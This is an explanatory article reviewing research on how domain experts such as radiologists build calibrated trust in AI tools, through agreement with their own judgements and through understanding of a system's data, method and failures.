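# How domain experts come to trust AI systems: agreement with expectations and understanding of the system

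## What trust in an AI system means and the two sources experts draw on

Researchers in psychology, human factors engineering and computer science study trust in AI systems. Some focus on domain experts, such as radiologists or weather forecasters, who are trained in the field where a system is used but usually not in AI. Unlike lay users, domain experts can check a system's answer against years of experience, and they are often responsible if the answer is wrong. Researchers ask what makes these experts willing to rely on a system, and whether that willingness matches how good the system is.

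Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*, observed radiologists at a US hospital who searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. Each radiologist read the scan alone, then clicked to see the output of an AI tool, which circled suspected nodules on the image without giving reasons. Sometimes neither the radiologist nor the tool found anything, and one radiologist described feeling "very comfortable" reporting a clear scan after such a match. More often the two results differed. Another radiologist, faced with a difference, wanted to know how the tool could tell that one spot was a nodule and another was not. A third saw three circles he had not expected, rechecked the images for each, accepted two and overruled one.

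The comfort after the match is a small example of expectation-based trust, which grows because a system's outputs agree with what the expert expected. The question about the spots is a step toward understanding-based trust, which grows because the expert knows how the system processes data and where it fails. One of the radiologists already had some of that knowledge. He quickly dismissed two circles because he recognised bits of bone that can pass for nodules, which he could do without knowing anything about the tool's neural network. Both labels are descriptive rather than standard terms in the literature.

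The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the system and the expert give the same answer. An expectation violation is an output that differs from what the expert expected, such as an unexpected circle in the example above. Verification means checking a single output by a method independent of the system that produced it, such as going back to the images.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews how people work with autopilots, process controllers and other automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust in this sense applies only when an expert could lose something if the system failed. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output.

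Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so it "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as they put it. An operator may trust a controller but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect reliance.

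An expert can therefore rely on a system without trusting it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) notes that many software developers distrust the accuracy of AI coding assistants but use them anyway. One plausible reason is time pressure. Another is that developers can check the code by running it, so an assistant is useful even to someone who expects it to be wrong fairly often. An expert can also trust a system without relying on it. *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 radiologists at two European hospitals, notes that a radiologist may personally trust a tool but not use it until the institution has completed its own validation, meaning a test of the tool's accuracy on cases with known answers.

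Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. They found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. The review covers automation broadly and gives no separate figure for domain experts.

Some philosophers argue that people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, because real trust needs a partner with good will or the capacity for commitment and an AI system has neither. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) summarise this argument in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* and reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, whether or not they are right to, and that this is a psychological fact worth studying. The dispute is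 partly about words, because reliance in the philosophers' sense can be an attitude, while Lee and See use the word for an action.

### Trustworthiness and calibration

A system's trustworthiness is how well it actually does what someone relies on it to do. Calibration of trust is how closely an expert's trust matches that trustworthiness. Lee and See show this as a graph with trustworthiness along the bottom and trust up the side. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, rejecting it when it is right.

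Trained people can trust automation too much or too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Lee and See add two properties that matter even when trust is right on average. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in a system's capability barely changes trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A radiologist who trusts a nodule detector in open lung tissue but doubts it beside the ribs has more specific trust than a colleague who thinks it "pretty good" everywhere, even if both have the same overall opinion of it.

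Trust can also match a system's real capability by luck. Baltes and colleagues take from philosophy a distinction between well-grounded trust, which fits the system's real capability, and justified trust, which rests on good evidence. Someone who guesses the system's capability correctly has well-grounded trust that is not justified. Someone who relies in good faith on forged performance reports has justified trust that is not well grounded.

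### Performance, process and purpose

An expert's knowledge of a system can support trust on three grounds, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past, including its reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

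The radiologists whom Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed mentioned all of these. Seventeen of the 18 named accuracy and reliability as key to their trust, and 11 wanted evidence such as large clinical trials or peer-reviewed publications. Nine asked for transparency about who had made the program, how it reaches its conclusions and what might make it malfunction. Most did not want full technical detail. They wanted to understand the system about as well as they understand the physics of an MRI scanner, which is enough to notice that something has gone wrong. Sixteen said that the institution behind a system influenced their trust, with a preference for universities and non-commercial bodies over companies. This concern falls under purpose because it is largely about motive.

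People also reason from one ground for trust to another. An operator who has watched a machine perform well may infer that its inner workings are sound, and one who understands the workings can estimate how well it will perform. Lee and See report that trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and can be volatile when it has only one.

Process corresponds fairly well to understanding-based trust. Purpose corresponds to neither label, so experts rely on more than these two sources. Performance seems closest to expectation-based trust but matches it poorly, because it concerns whether the system gets things right, and an expert often cannot see that without feedback, which means learning the true answer to a case after the decision. Lebovitz and colleagues could not determine whether the breast radiologists they studied were right to set aside an AI tool's results, because they lacked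 full information about the patients' later health. Without feedback, experts have to use their own reading of a case in place of the true answer.

That substitution is reasonable when the expert is usually right. It fails when the expert and the system make the same mistake, because their agreement makes the expert more confident in it. This is called false confirmation. In the interview study *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*, a radiologist describes running the AI on a case that already looks certainly benign "just to see if AI shares my opinion". The radiologists in that study also wanted scientific validation, an assessment by an independent body and personal testing on thousands of mammograms, so they did not consider agreement sufficient.

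### Trust as an expected contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in an AI model in terms of contracts, which are stated or unstated commitments about what the model will do. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept vulnerability to what the model does. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. Finding most nodules and working equally well for patients of every race are separate contracts, so a doctor can sensibly trust a system with the first and distrust it with the second.

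An example from Jacovi and colleagues shows how knowledge of a model can matter even when its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance, but its errors have a pattern. With invented numbers, it might be right on 90 per cent of scans from one hospital and 10 per cent from another, with equally many scans from each. An expert who knows only the overall accuracy of 50 per cent should ignore the model, but one who knows the pattern can follow it on scans from the first hospital and be right nine times in ten. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is about whether the user can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

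Jacovi and colleagues then separate warranted trust from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. To test this, one could measure trust, secretly handicap the model or replace it with a perfect one, and measure trust again. Trust that comes from an attractive interface would fail this test, since the interface looks the same whatever the model does. They cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Even a good model can attract unwarranted trust, in which case the user avoids harm only by luck.

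Expectation-based trust has mixed results on this test. If the expert is usually right, a worse system will disagree with them more often, and their trust will fall, as it should. But on cases the expert regularly gets wrong, improving the system increases disagreement and may therefore reduce trust.

In this account, warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. For an AI model, the evidence may be the opinion of other experts, results from actual use or performance on a test set, and the trust is only as well founded as the evaluation. A test on one population of patients supports trusting the model with another only to the extent that the two populations are alike. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, and they compare it to trusting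 a doctor who cites respectable studies.

Intrinsic trust depends on both understanding and expectation, so it can't be paired with understanding alone, with expectation left to extrinsic trust. Under the original definition, the user must comprehend the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's prior idea of good reasoning for the task. A lay person who can follow a small decision tree but has no idea how the task should be done gains no intrinsic trust by following it. Presumably, neither does an expert who follows the tree perfectly but thinks its rules are medical nonsense. Kelly's *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* describes intrinsic trust simply as trust based on interpretability, which leaves out the second condition.

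Extrinsic trust also need not come from agreement with the expert's expectations. An expert may trust a system because of a published trial on cases the expert has never seen and made no predictions about.

### Answers, reasons and records

"What the expert expected" can refer to several things. An expert can compare the system's answer with their own, as the radiologist does after reading a scan alone. They can also compare the system's reasons with those a competent colleague would give, or check whether its past accuracy meets the standard the work demands. Expectation-based trust in the strict sense concerns answers. Trust based on matching reasons draws on both expectations and understanding, because the expert has to understand the reasons before judging them. A good record can support trust without either source, although a record that breaks errors down by type of case also adds to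 understanding by showing the expert where the system fails.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) offers some support for this division. In the study, people thought aloud while working on two prediction tasks with AI predictions and explanations. The researchers identified intuitions about the outcome, the features relevant to it and the AI's limitations. The first two correspond closely to answers and reasons. The third is broader than a record of accuracy, since people may suspect a limitation that no figures have shown them. The study concerned decision-makers in general, so it is evidence of the kinds of comparison people make, but not of how often specialists make them.

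An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the system's output, and plausible if it looks right to the expert, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and colleagues' two conditions amount to requiring both, because the reasoning that the user comprehends must be the model's true reasoning and the user must find it agreeable. An explanation that is only plausible can produce the same feeling of trust, but that trust is not warranted under their test, because the explanation could still look right if the model got worse.

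### What questionnaires and behaviour measure

Most researchers measure trust in a system by asking people whether they trust it, using either one direct question or a scale of many items. Everett and colleagues point out that the scales often mix questions about trust with questions about perceived trustworthiness, which is whether people think the system is reliable, so a single score can reflect both.

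Behavioural measures record what people do with the system's output. The simplest is acceptance, the share of outputs that a person follows. To measure change of answer, researchers have the expert answer alone, see the system's answer and then decide again. If the answers are numbers, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is the change in the expert's answer divided by the difference between the system's answer and the expert's first answer. Suppose a radiologist estimates a child's bone age at 100 months, sees 110 from the system and settles on 104. The weight of advice is (104 − 100)/(110 − 100) = 0.4.

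These measures can give different results for the same person. A radiologist who reaches the same answer as a tool on 90 scans out of 100 and overrides it on the other ten has an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, but her rate of changed answers is zero. Her weight of advice cannot be calculated for the 90 matching scans, because the formula divides by the difference between her initial answer and the tool's, which is zero. Change-of-answer measures therefore provide no evidence of trust in exactly the cases where expectation-based trust would grow, while the acceptance rate includes all of those cases as successes for the system.

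Questionnaires can cover those cases, but the results are hard to interpret. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to an AI tool that detects bleeding inside the skull. Thirty-three (50.8 per cent) said they trusted the output when it agreed with their own reading, and two (3.1 per cent) said they trusted it when it conflicted. Only 21 agreed that the tool correctly identifies most haemorrhages. So at least 12 of the 33 who trusted the output when it matched their reading did not agree that the tool identifies most haemorrhages.

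Some of that may not be trust by Jacovi and colleagues' standard. They argue that a user who is already confident of the answer and does not depend on the model takes no risk, so the question of trust does not arise. This argument does not apply to a radiologist who was unsure before the match, but the survey item does not separate the two cases.

Experiments also show that people's stated trust does not always match their behaviour. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In a cross-cultural study of moral advice described by Everett and colleagues, participants reported less trust in AI advisors than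 in human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts for both. These participants were not specialists judging cases in their own field.

The best overview of how researchers study trust in medical AI is a scoping review, which maps a field without pooling its results into one estimate. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, gathered 140 empirical studies from January 2015 to October 2025, of which 57 explicitly measured trust. Among these, 41 used self-report, 19 used interviews or other qualitative methods, 17 used observed behaviour and six used a calibration measure, with some studies counted more than once. Twenty-eight reported gains in subjective trust, confidence or willingness to use the system. Eleven reported a favourable change in behaviour, such as overriding the system less or taking its advice more often.

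Most of the drop from 28 to 11 could reflect what researchers chose to measure, so it is not evidence that experts lose trust before they act on it. Far fewer studies measured behaviour than used self-report. Twenty-eight is about two thirds of the 41 studies with self-report, and 11 is about two thirds of the 17 with behavioural measures. The comparison is rough, since the categories overlap and some of the 28 may have relied on interviews. Strong and colleagues conclude that the studies cannot establish how far stated trust and observed reliance diverge, or in which direction.

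They also warn that a rise in reported trust doesn't necessarily mean reliance is well calibrated. Ten of the 57 studies described miscalibration or other negative effects, including clinicians who accepted incorrect recommendations and clinicians who dismissed alerts. More acceptance is an improvement only if the accepted outputs are right, so researchers have to score reliance against the correct answers.

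## How agreement with the expert's own answer builds trust

Researchers can score reliance against correct answers because they pick cases whose answers they know, but experts at work often don't have those answers. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain that in chest radiology, most conditions have no definitive test. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can show that a heart is enlarged, for example. Where a test exists, doctors often decide whether to order it based on the radiologist's recommendation, so a radiologist who wrongly calls a scan clear may never find out. In other fields the answer comes years later, or the decision itself prevents anyone from learning it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of college admissions, where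 nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

An expert in this position can still judge a system by whether its answer matches their own and how confident they were in their own answer. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) propose that people combine the two using an "agreement-in-confidence heuristic".

The expert reaches an answer with some degree of confidence, then sees the system's answer. If the expert is 95 per cent sure that a scan is clear and the system reports a nodule, then by the expert's own reckoning there is a 5 per cent chance that the system is right, and trust should fall sharply. If the expert is only 60 per cent sure, there is a 40 per cent chance that the system is right, so the disagreement is only weak evidence against it. Similarly, a match suggests that the system is right if the expert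 is sure of the answer, but suggests very little if the expert is nearly guessing. Over many cases, the expert forms an opinion of the system from these adjustments without needing any feedback.

### What an agreement rate shows about accuracy

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as nodule or no nodule. The expert is right in a share *a* of cases and the system in a share *b*. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the expert gets wrong than on the others. The two agree when both are right, which happens in a share *ab* of cases. They also agree when both are wrong, which happens in a share (1 − a)(1 − b), because with only two answers available two wrong answers must match. So:

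agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time will agree with a 95 per cent accurate system in 77 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), and with an 80 per cent accurate system in 68 per cent. An expert who ranks the two systems by agreement will therefore rank them correctly.

However, an expert who takes the agreement rate as the system's accuracy will estimate the better system's accuracy at 77 per cent, below her own 80 per cent. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that judging advisers by agreement alone underrates good ones unless the person judging them is never wrong.

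An expert who knew her own accuracy could correct for this by rearranging the formula:

b = (agreement + a − 1) / (2a − 1)

In the example this gives (0.77 + 0.8 − 1) / (1.6 − 1) = 0.57 / 0.6 = 0.95, the system's true accuracy. The correction is sensitive to *a*. If the expert believed she was right 90 per cent of the time, she would estimate the system's accuracy at about 84 per cent. If she were right only half the time, the denominator would be zero. She would agree with any system 50 per cent of the time, however accurate it was, so someone who is guessing learns nothing from agreement.

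An expert's confidence is useful because agreement rises with the system's accuracy at the rate 2a − 1, which is larger on cases where the expert is usually right. Suppose the expert's 80 per cent accuracy is an average of 95 per cent on the half of her cases she finds clear and 65 per cent on the half she finds hard. On the clear cases she will agree with the 95 per cent system 90.5 per cent of the time and with the 80 per cent system 77 per cent of the time, a gap of 13.5 points. On the hard cases the figures are 63.5 and 59 per cent, a gap of 4.5 points. An expert who gives more weight to the cases she is sure about will therefore find out sooner which system is better.

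All of this assumes that the system's errors are independent of the expert's. If the 80 per cent system instead makes exactly the mistakes she makes, its accuracy is unchanged, but it agrees with her in 100 per cent of cases. It now looks better than the 95 per cent system, which disagrees with her in 23 cases out of 100, even though she is wrong in 19 of those 23. Giving extra weight to the cases she is sure about doesn't help, because the system that shares her errors also matches her on all of those cases.

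In principle, she could detect that the errors overlap. If they were independent, she would agree with even a perfect system only as often as she was right, which is 80 per cent of the time, so a higher rate would reveal the overlap. (At 100 per cent agreement, the formula for *b* gives an impossible accuracy of 1.33.) But she would need to know her own accuracy, which is hard to learn without feedback. Smaller overlaps are even harder to detect. Depending on how many errors they share, she can agree with a system that is 80 per cent accurate in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and with one that is 95 per cent accurate in 75 to 85 per cent.

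### Virtual advisers in a dot-counting task

Pescetelli and Yeung ran three experiments to test whether people judge advisers in this way. The participants were lay volunteers, and the advisers were virtual people with a photograph and a recorded voice. Because the experiments involved neither AI nor domain experts, the results are about how people generally take advice.

On each trial, two boxes of dots appeared for 160 milliseconds. The participant chose the box with more dots, marked their confidence on a scale, heard an adviser's answer and then marked the scale again. The software adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 per cent of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others got no feedback on individual trials. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires and measured influence by how far the advice moved a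 participant's confidence.

In Experiment 1, with 46 participants, the advisers' errors were independent of the participant's. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. Participants trusted the more accurate advisers more and moved further towards their answers, with no significant difference between the groups with and without feedback. Each group had only 23 people, so the experiment could have missed an effect of feedback. In the no-feedback group alone, accuracy clearly affected how much influence advisers had, but its effect on trust ratings was not statistically significant.

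In Experiment 2, with another 46 participants, the researchers removed this independence by controlling how often each adviser agreed with the participant's right answers and with their wrong ones, so that accuracy and agreement varied separately. The table shows the design for ten meetings with each adviser, in seven of which the participant would typically be right.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Agreement rate | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong |
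|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agreeing | 80% | 80% | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |
| Accurate, disagreeing | 80% | 60% | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 |
| Inaccurate, agreeing | 60% | 80% | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 |
| Inaccurate, disagreeing | 60% | 60% | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 |

The inaccurate but agreeing adviser resembles a colleague who shares the participant's blind spots. It agreed with participants slightly more often when they were wrong (83 per cent) than when they were right (79 per cent), so an ideal reasoner would have become less confident each time the adviser agreed.

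Without feedback, participants' trust ratings followed the agreement rate, with no detectable effect of accuracy. Accuracy did have a small effect, at the edge of significance, on how much the advice influenced them, but agreement had a larger one. With feedback, accuracy affected trust ratings more than agreement did. Agreement still raised the ratings, even though these participants had the information to see that an agreeing and a disagreeing adviser were equally accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that confirmation bias may be the reason, with participants giving more weight to a match than to a mismatch.

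The researchers then compared people's judgements with three simple learning rules, run on the participants' own trials. The accuracy rule uses feedback to count how often an adviser is right. The plain agreement rule counts every match with the participant's answer as correct and every mismatch as an error. The confidence-weighted rule does the same but scales each match or mismatch by how sure the participant was beforehand. In Experiment 1, all three rules favoured the same advisers. In Experiment 2, the accuracy rule separated advisers by accuracy alone, while the plain agreement rule separated them by agreement and barely, if at all, by accuracy. The confidence-weighted rule separated them by both, because people tend to be surer when they are right. When two advisers agree with a participant equally often, the more accurate one agrees more often on the trials the participant got right.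 The no-feedback group's behaviour therefore matched the confidence-weighted rule, but their questionnaire answers matched the plain agreement rule.

Experiment 3 tested the role of confidence more directly. Its three advisers were all 70 per cent accurate and agreed with participants 58 per cent of the time, so participants could not have distinguished them using either of the simpler rules. The advisers differed in when they agreed. On trials where the participant was right, a "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80 per cent of the time if the participant was very confident and 60 per cent if the participant was unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased adviser agreed 70 per cent of the time regardless of confidence. Among the 23 participants without feedback, the bias-sharing adviser got the highest trust ratings, significantly above the unbiased adviser but not the anti-bias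 one. Among the 25 with feedback, the anti-bias adviser was rated highest, which was sensible because this adviser offered support when participants were unsure and could use it.

The confidence-weighted rule only partly fits these results. It predicted the lowest ratings for the anti-bias adviser, but participants without feedback rated the unbiased one lowest. Across the three experiments, the rule did predict these participants' final confidence slightly better than plain agreement did.

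### Reliance on machine learning models

Lu and Yin tested the idea by asking lay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether a person at a real speed-dating event had wanted to see their date again. Each worker made a prediction, saw an AI model's prediction and then gave a final answer.

In their first experiment, 301 workers began with 20 cases that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. The model matched the majority answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these cases, depending on the group. The researchers kept its accuracy at 70 per cent in every group by making it disagree with one incorrect majority answer for every correct one it disagreed with. All the workers then saw the same model predictions on ten harder cases. Nobody received feedback.

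Workers who had seen more agreement relied more on the model in the harder cases. The difference between the highest and lowest agreement groups was significant, and the trend was the same whether the model's predictions were right or wrong. Workers in the higher agreement groups also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable. They said they better understood how it would help them, although they had learned nothing more about how it worked. A feeling of understanding can therefore come from agreement alone, so an expert who says "I understand this system" may be reporting expectation-based trust.

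In the second experiment, with 466 workers, the researchers showed each worker the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50 or 80 per cent. After that, accuracy significantly affected reliance, but earlier agreement no longer did. When the figure was 80 per cent, workers still rated the agreeing model as more competent and reliable, but they did not follow it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people who had often disagreed with the model, then learned its accuracy, began to doubt themselves. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may react differently from someone predicting strangers' dates, so the result does not show that a published accuracy figure would matter more to experts than agreement.

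The third experiment varied how confident people were on the cases where they agreed and disagreed with the model. It had 402 workers, and the main analysis used 308 of them. Confident agreement did not always raise reliance, and confident disagreement lowered it only among people who had also been sure about most of the cases where they agreed with the model. Confidence therefore did not simply scale the effect of each match or mismatch. Lu and Yin think self-doubt may again be part of the reason, since people who were unsure on the cases where they matched the model also rated their own accuracy lower.

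*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect on reliance. Its 493 participants, also lay workers on Mechanical Turk, predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. On ten difficult cases, the algorithm matched the participant's own answer nine times, five times or once. Without feedback, participants who saw five matches relied on the algorithm somewhat more than those who saw one, on some measures, but nine matches did not increase reliance further. The researchers suggest that people who saw nine matches may have found the algorithm redundant.

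Several differences in design could explain the conflict with Lu and Yin. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases that people found difficult, where a match is weak evidence that the algorithm is right. They also showed all participants the algorithm's probability estimates and told them in advance that these were well calibrated, which gave them a reason to trust the algorithm apart from agreement.

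When participants received no feedback, agreement raised their confidence in their own predictions, which was its one consistent effect in the study. Average confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale with five matches than with one. Agreement can make people more confident in themselves without making them trust the system more, and this is the first step towards false confirmation.

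### Evidence from experts

Direct tests with domain experts are rarer and less well controlled. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 UK radiographers with extra training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each assessed 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder. After giving their own reading, they saw a heatmap marking the parts of the image that contributed most to the AI's output, and later the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. They rated their trust from 0 to 5 after seeing the heatmap and again after seeing the verdict.

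Trust was higher when the radiographers agreed with the AI. The rank correlation was 0.58 for agreement with the heatmap and 0.37 for agreement with the verdict, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the radiographers rated the AI case by case. An expert who thinks the AI is right about one wrist will naturally give it a higher score for that wrist, and that needn't carry over to the next patient. Image quality may also explain some of the link, since agreement and trust were both higher for clearer images. Trust had no detectable connection with willingness to change a diagnosis, and the radiographers said they would change theirs in only two of 216 responses.

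Cancer specialists also tended to put more trust in AI recommendations they agreed with. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025), physicians and trainees chose radiotherapy doses for past patients, first alone and then with a recommendation from an AI system. Nine of them judged eight lung cancer cases, and eight judged nine liver cancer cases. The correlation between their trust in each recommendation and their agreement with it was 0.59 for the lung cases and 0.70 for the liver cases.

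However, Niraula and colleagues measured agreement by how close the clinician's final dose was to the recommended one. Clinicians who trust a recommendation tend to move towards it, which produces the same correlation even if the match with their initial dose had no effect. Testing whether initial agreement builds trust would require comparing trust with the distance between the recommendation and the dose the clinician chose before seeing it.

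Some experts' accounts of their trust fit the idea that agreement with their own answer builds it. In a survey of Swedish breast radiologists, *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, one respondent would trust AI to a fairly high degree on easy cases and to a fairly low degree when the breast tissue was harder to assess. On easy cases, radiologists can be sure of the answer and see the AI match it. The comment could equally come from knowing that AI makes more mistakes on difficult tissue.

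The expert studies show that agreement and trust are correlated, but not that one causes the other. The experiments with lay participants varied agreement while holding the AI's accuracy fixed, but neither Rainey and colleagues nor Niraula and colleagues did this.

### When experts and systems make the same errors

Agreement is a reasonable guide to a system's quality if the expert is competent and the system's errors are independent of the expert's. Giving more weight to agreement when the expert is confident improves this guide only if the expert is also more confident when right than when wrong. Professional training does not guarantee this. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. An expert who is confidently wrong about a type of case will lose the most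 trust in a good system over the cases where it could have helped most.

Independence is harder to secure, because an expert and a system often work from the same material. If both read the same X-ray, a shadow that looks like disease can mislead both. Agarwal and colleagues found evidence of this overlap among 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Among cases with the same correct diagnosis, independent estimates would be unrelated, but radiologists who had not seen the AI's output still gave higher probabilities to the cases where the AI did too.

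Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models to the way radiologists changed their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though the two overlapped. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their performance on average.

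Treating two opinions as independent when they share evidence leads to overconfidence. Suppose half of all patients have a condition, and a radiologist and an AI each put the probability at 80 per cent after seeing the same image. If their evidence is independent, the odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. If both rely on exactly the same feature of the image, the second opinion adds nothing and the probability is still 80 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues studied beliefs about patients rather than trust in the AI, but radiologists who overlook shared evidence when judging a patient would presumably also overlook it when judging the AI by how often it agrees with them.

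Training can create shared errors too. Suppose radiologists routinely miss faint nodules beside the ribs, and a company trains a system on scans that radiologists have labelled. The system will learn to call those scans clear, and a radiologist who checks it against her own readings will find that they agree. Asking a colleague may not help, because the colleague had the same training. Lu and Yin warn that people who judge by agreement may also rely too little on systems whose strengths complement their own.

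Validation avoids the problem only if the reference answers come from somewhere else. Rainey and colleagues had no established diagnoses for their X-rays, so they used the radiographers' own majority verdict as the truth and could not tell whether trust based on agreement was well placed. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the judgements of five experienced chest radiologists, and they state that "accuracy" in their study means agreement with that standard. They argue that patients would probably benefit if diagnoses moved closer to the consensus of several highly qualified specialists, and they note that the US Food and Drug Administration often uses similar standards to evaluate medical AI. A panel cancels out individual readers' mistakes but not an error that most of the profession makes, and a system with the same error would score well against the panel. Researchers need evidence other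 than image readings, such as a biopsy, to expose that kind of error.

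## How knowing what a system does with data builds trust

A radiologist can sometimes foresee that a system will share her errors before a biopsy exposes one. If she knows that its developers trained it on scans labelled by radiologists, its agreement that a scan is clear will do little to reassure her, because it may miss the same things radiologists miss. She can work this out without knowing about neural networks. Understanding a system involves several kinds of knowledge, and an expert can have some without the others.

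### What an expert can know about a system

PrISM, a prototype for mental health screening, illustrates each kind. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes the model and how psychologists at a Danish online clinic responded to it. Using forms that patients fill in before their first interview, PrISM estimates which of four conditions the clinic should treat: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

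Knowing what data the developers used helps an expert judge whether a system's test results apply to a new case. PrISM's developers built and tested it on the records of 1,068 adults who had come to Denmark's national internet psychiatry service. A psychologist who knows this can ask whether a new patient resembles them. An adult who seeks online help for panic attacks probably does, but a teenager on a psychiatric ward does not, so the model's accuracy on those adults is weak evidence that it will be accurate for her.

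The source of the "correct" answers matters as well. For each record, the developers counted the clinic psychologists' choice of treatment as correct. PrISM therefore predicts what those psychologists would do, which may differ from what would help the patient most. When it agrees with one of them, she learns that she has probably decided as her colleagues would.

PrISM's inputs for each new case are questionnaire answers and eight personal details, but not what patients write in their own words. One psychologist explained that a patient's scores can look like clear-cut depression while the text shows that the clinic should reject the application. A psychologist who knows that the model doesn't receive the text has a good reason to overrule it in such a case, however sure its prediction appears.

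An expert who knows a system's method can predict how its output depends on its inputs. PrISM adds up the answers within each questionnaire, using weights that cannot be negative, then combines these scores with the personal details to give each condition a probability. Because no weight is negative, a higher answer can never lower a questionnaire's score. If a psychologist raised one answer and the score fell, she would know that something was broken. Complete technical detail is less useful. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a user study of machine learning explanations, participants found a description of the model's architecture both hard to understand and not detailed enough.

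An expert can also know where a system fails. PrISM had a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on patients the developers held back for testing. This figure is the share of patients the model classified correctly in each condition, averaged over the four conditions. An average can hide a pattern, as with Jacovi and colleagues' model that is right half the time. A psychologist who knew which condition the model missed most often would look for that condition herself.

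Finally, an expert can know how a system expresses uncertainty. PrISM processes each patient's data 100 times, randomly switching off 5 per cent of part of the network each time, and shows the spread of the results as a violin plot, which is widest where most results fall. Two patients could both have an average probability of 70 per cent for depression, with results running from 65 to 75 per cent for one and from 40 to 95 per cent for the other. The second estimate depends heavily on which parts of the network were active, so the psychologist should give it less weight. A small spread doesn't guarantee that an estimate is right, because a model can produce consistent but wrong results. PrISM's estimates should be less certain for patients unlike those in its training data, but Kelly and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

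Each of these facts can raise or lower trust. An expert learns from them which cases to trust the system with, so her trust becomes more specific in Lee and See's sense.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 chest X-ray models

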